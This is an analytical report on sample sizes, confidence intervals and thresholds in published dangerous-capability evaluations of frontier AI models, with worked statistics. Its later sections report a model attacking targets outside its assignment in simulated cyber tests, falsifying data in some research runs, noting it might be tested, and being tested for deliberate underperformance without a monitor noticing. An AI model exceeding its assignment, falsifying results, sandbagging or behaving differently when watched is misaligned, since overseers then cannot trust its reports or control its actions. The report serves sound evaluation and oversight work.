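Most hierarchical models have no short formula for sample size, but evaluators can simulate the test. They choose a true success rate and a spread between tasks, then generate thousands of data sets. They analyse each one as planned and count how often the rule clears the AI model. They do this with the true rate set at the threshold, to find the rate of missed dangers, and again with a harmless rate, to find the power.

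In a simplified example that can be calculated exactly, the 95% rule with the flat prior clears an AI model that succeeds at most twice in 60 attempts. The rule assumes that attempts are independent. The table shows what happens when success rates instead vary between tasks according to a beta distribution with an intraclass correlation of 0.5.

| Design | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a model with a 10% rate | With a 2% rate |
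|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks, 1 attempt each | 2 | 5% | 88% |
| 20 tasks, 3 attempts each | 2 | 14% | 81% |
| 20 tasks, 3 attempts each | 1 | 7% | 67% |
| 20 tasks, 3 attempts each | 0 | 2% | 48% |
| 40 tasks, 3 attempts each | 4 | 4% | 84% |

With 20 tasks, the evaluators can't both limit missed dangers to 5% and have reasonable power. With 40 tasks they can, but they need 120 attempts to do about as well as they would with 60 attempts at 60 different tasks.

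The answer depends on the assumed spread, so evaluators should repeat the simulation for every spread they consider plausible, including one in which the AI model always succeeds on a few tasks and never on the rest. They should also generate some of the data from a statistical model other than the one they plan to fit. If the rule misses too many dangerous models in any of these simulations, evaluators need more tasks or a stricter rule before they run the first attempt.

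## What recent model reports state about their samples

Outsiders need much of the information in an analysis plan to check a developer's conclusion about a dangerous capability. Two recent model reports give the number of tasks for most of their capability tests, but much less of the other information such a plan would contain.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model that OpenAI places at "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers CWM, a fairly small open-weight model for writing code. In the table, "not stated" means the written description of the test doesn't give the item. The developer may still have done the work, and a chart or appendix may contain the figure.

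| Item | ProtocolQA (OpenAI) | TroubleshootingBench (OpenAI) | Research debugging (OpenAI) | Cybench (Meta) | Hack The Box (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 108 questions | 156 questions | 41 bugs | 40 challenges | 10 machines |
| Attempts per task | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 10 | 10 |
| Interval and method | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
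| Clustering | Not stated | Three questions on each of 52 protocols, no adjustment stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Threshold | 54% | 36.4% | Mentioned without a figure | Results of three other open models | Results of three other open models |
| Threshold set beforehand | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reason for number of tasks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Whole public set | Not stated |
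| Handling of many tests | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI had used several of its tests on earlier models, so it probably chose those thresholds before it tested Astra. Meta makes ten attempts and counts a challenge as solved if any succeeds, explaining that real attackers have several chances.

### A biology score just below its threshold

OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model could help novices create known biological threats. One of them, ProtocolQA, has questions about correcting errors in published laboratory procedures. Its threshold is 54%, the 80th percentile score among 19 scientists with PhDs. Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% if refusals count as successes, which OpenAI reports as below the threshold.

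The higher score equals 49 correct answers out of 108. If the questions are independent and representative of all questions of this kind, the exact two-sided 95% interval runs from 36% to 55%, which includes the 54% threshold. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 53.7%, just below the threshold, so whether the result rules out a true score of 54% depends on which kind of interval the evaluators use.

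The number of attempts per question also matters. With one attempt each, 44 right answers would give 40.74% and 45 would give 41.67%, so the lower score of 41.36% is impossible unless graders gave partial credit. It matches 134 right answers out of 324, or three attempts per question. If attempts at the same question have a correlation of 0.74, the median that Zhou and colleagues found for programming problems, an approximate two-sided interval is 37% to 53.9%, with its upper end barely below the threshold.

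The threshold is less certain than the score. If the 19 scientists are a random sample of such experts, the 95% confidence interval for the true 80th percentile runs from the eighth-highest score in the group to the highest. OpenAI had only 12 experts for TroubleshootingBench, and in a random sample of that size there is a 7% chance that all of them score below the true 80th percentile.

None of this changed OpenAI's decision to apply the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Astra was above the threshold on the other three tests.

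### How refusals move the scores

OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for OpenAI, excludes refused questions. The next table shows OpenAI's own results under all three possible treatments of refusals, assuming that they earned no credit in the original scores.

| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes | Threshold |
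|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Adjusting for refusals changes the outcome only for the test of tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists rarely write down. That test has 60 questions. The highest score, 54 successes, has an exact interval from 79.5% to 96.2%, so it is not clearly above 80%. OpenAI reports both the original and the adjusted scores, so readers can see how much the results depend on refusals. It attributes most of the large jumps in some reported scores to safety training rather than a change in ability.

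TroubleshootingBench's questions are clustered, because experts wrote three about each protocol. OpenAI uses this result to conclude that the model has a capability, so the stricter check uses the unadjusted figure of 48.4%. With one attempt per question, the 95% interval around that figure stays above the threshold if the correlation between questions on the same protocol is below about 0.68. OpenAI's conclusion on this test is therefore fairly safe despite the clustering.

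### Claims that a model is below a level

Sample sizes matter more when a result leads a developer to apply fewer safeguards. OpenAI concluded that Astra does not reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement. In one of the tests behind that conclusion, models try to find the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, a task that had taken its researchers hours to days. Astra scored 78.05%, which OpenAI describes as below its indicative threshold.

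That score equals 32 of 41, with an exact 95% interval from 62% to 89%. The interval supports the claim that Astra is below the threshold only if the threshold is about 90% or higher. If it were 85%, for example, the result would be inconclusive. The judgement also relied on four other tests. OpenAI points out that small training tasks don't show whether a model could run a full-scale project.

A large sample can also fail to reduce the main uncertainty. OpenAI has four tests for whether a model could help experts design new biological threats, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. In one, it predicted how well 1,100 variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the measurements, against a threshold of 0.600. Sampling error for 1,100 independent variants is about ±0.05, so the upper end of the interval is near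 0.57. This is good evidence about variants of that virus, but for a claim about biological design in general, all 1,100 form a single cluster. Another test covers three viruses and 35 animal proteins, so a conclusion about new viruses is based on only three viruses.

OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and expects to change them. It based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also replaced two older tests, and says it was working on the replacements before it began testing Astra. OpenAI published the old results a final time and explained what was wrong with the tests. In one test, the name of a setting in the test environment revealed how many of the options were correct.

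Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) is more explicit about an inconclusive result. The laboratory assessed 18 models and sorted the risks into green, yellow and red zones. It reported that no model had crossed a red line, the level at which development or deployment should stop. But for biological and chemical risks, it said it could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, which requires stronger safeguards. The laboratory thus treated a lack of evidence as a reason for caution, which matches the third outcome that a decision rule needs.

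### Comparisons with other models

Meta's argument for releasing CWM is that the model adds no frontier risk beyond that of models people can already download. Meta compared CWM with Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b. It did not try to show that CWM is below a fixed level of capability.

| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, challenges solved out of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
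| Hack The Box, machines taken over out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta's own exploitation tasks, solved out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Meta describes CWM's results as comparable to or below those of the other models, which is accurate for the scores. To show that CWM is no more capable on similar tasks, Meta would also need a margin and an interval. On Cybench, CWM solved one challenge fewer than gpt-oss-120b. An unpaired 95% interval for the difference runs from about 22 percentage points below gpt-oss-120b to 17 points above it, so the data don't exclude a 15-point rise in the share of challenges an attacker could solve. All four models attempted the same challenges, so a paired analysis might give a much narrower interval, but it requires the results for each challenge.

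In the Hack The Box test, CWM made ten attempts at each of ten machines and never took one over. If the machines represent a wider population, the 95% upper bound on the share that CWM could take over within ten attempts is 26%. Meta gave the models information about each machine's weaknesses and supplied the answer to any step they failed. An attacker without this help would probably do worse, which makes the result more reassuring than the bound alone.

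Counting only whether any of ten attempts succeeded gives a challenge solved once the same credit as one solved every time, which discards information Meta had already collected. Publishing the total number of successes in the 400 Cybench attempts would let readers estimate the single-attempt success rate as well. Meta acknowledges a related problem in its biology tests, where its intervals combine uncertainty from the choice of questions with uncertainty from the variation between answers to the same question.

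Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. This is again a claim that a difference is small, so it needs a stated margin. Such comparisons also depend on the models' safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards, so the same test could give very different results for each.

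Large differences are easier to establish. In an OpenAI test with 22 hacking targets, Astra broke 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. A paired test gives a p-value of at most 1.2%, whether or not Astra also broke the target that Sol did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* uses tasks involving current software and hardware without planted weaknesses. Astra solved 86 of the 226 and Sol solved 34, a difference of 23 percentage points with an unpaired interval of about ±8.

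Neither model solved any of Irregular's seven hardest tasks. If those seven are representative of a wider set of such tasks, the upper bound on the share Astra could solve is 35%. Irregular does not claim that Astra is incapable of such attacks, and seven tasks are too few to support that claim. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also found low statistical power in several widely cited evaluations.

### Intervals that reveal the sample

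OpenAI does publish intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful help. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, with a 95% interval from 88.4% to 94.4%. The description doesn't include the number of prompts, but the interval widths across categories and models are roughly what 360 to 400 independent prompts per category would produce. If OpenAI widened the intervals to account for similarity between prompts, the actual number would be higher. The intervals for two later models in the same table are lopsided like Wilson intervals, while Astra's are nearly symmetric, so OpenAI may have used two methods, though the choice makes little difference at this sample size.

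OpenAI tested whether Astra can deliberately underperform without a monitor noticing. It reports using 400 questions with three answers each and 50 programming tasks with three attempts each, and calculating Wilson intervals, which assume independent results. For a rate near 50% on the programming tasks, the margin of error would be about ±8 points if all 150 attempts were independent, but with a correlation of 0.74 between attempts at the same task, the correct margin is about ±13 points.

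### AISI's test of unauthorised attacks

AISI published separate results on Astra on 28 September 2026. It simulated difficult cybersecurity tests and checked whether the model would attack targets outside its assignment. Other AI models simulated every response, so nothing real was at risk. AISI found that Astra attacked such targets more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that this happened in 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

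The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs, and the percentages imply a minimum for that number. A result of 29.2% requires at least 24 runs, and 6.3% requires at least 16. If both models had the same number of runs, each had at least 48.

| Runs (Astra, Sol) | Attacks (Astra, Sol) | Chance of so large a gap if the true rates are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 24, 16 | 7, 1 | 11% |
| 48, 48 | 14, 3 | 0.6% |
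| 96, 96 | 28, 6 | Below 0.02% |

If the runs were independent and equal in number, the difference is therefore significant whatever that number was. With 48 runs each, the 95% interval for the difference would still be wide, from about 8 to 37 points. The evidence would be weaker if some runs shared a scenario.

OpenAI's report contains counts from an AISI evaluation of the same behaviour. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. The exact intervals are about 9–15% and 0.05–1.4%, so chance can't explain the difference if the runs were independent. If the runs for each wording instead came from ten scenarios, with a correlation of 0.1 within each, there would be about 85 effective runs per wording, and the difference would still be significant.

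The 12% rate in OpenAI's report is well below 29.2%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the two figures probably come from different setups or count different actions. Anyone who cites either rate should also give the model's instructions, because a small change to them cut the 12% rate to 0.4%.

Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated. AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour, and more runs of the same simulation would not settle the question. Apollo Research had the same problem with a much larger sample. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm this would do. The zero-success bound for the second result is 0.015%. But Astra's reasoning included references to being tested in 41–51% of Apollo's samples, depending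 on the effort setting, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

### Why reports leave details out

Some details could help an attacker. OpenAI withholds its detailed biological threat scenarios, which it shared with selected outside reviewers, and the names of products in which Astra found previously unknown flaws. This risk is a good reason not to publish test questions or attack methods, but it rarely applies to the number of attempts, the type of interval or the date a threshold was set.

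Time before release is a more general constraint. Apollo had three days for its tests. AISI had limited time and could not complete its agent-based tests of how easily others can monitor Astra. Some tests also take a long time to repeat. In one, up to 64 copies of an agent worked for 29 hours before Astra broke into a web browser, then needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Running this 41-hour process 29 times to measure a success rate would take about seven weeks of continuous work on a single setup. Developers can still report that they made one attempt and explain why they stopped there.

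Many decisions also rest on judgement across several sources instead of a single test, so no single confidence interval could summarise the evidence. OpenAI based its Critical rating for cyber capability on benchmarks, expert-supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system, and Irregular's results. These sources did not fully agree, as OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into hardened software, while Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

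A judgement that a model remains below a level is harder to check. OpenAI reports that three of its four tests for the High biological level were above their thresholds and that none of the four for the Critical level was. It does not report how many would have been enough to change either decision. Readers therefore could not predict which safeguards the model would receive if one test were above its threshold and three were below.
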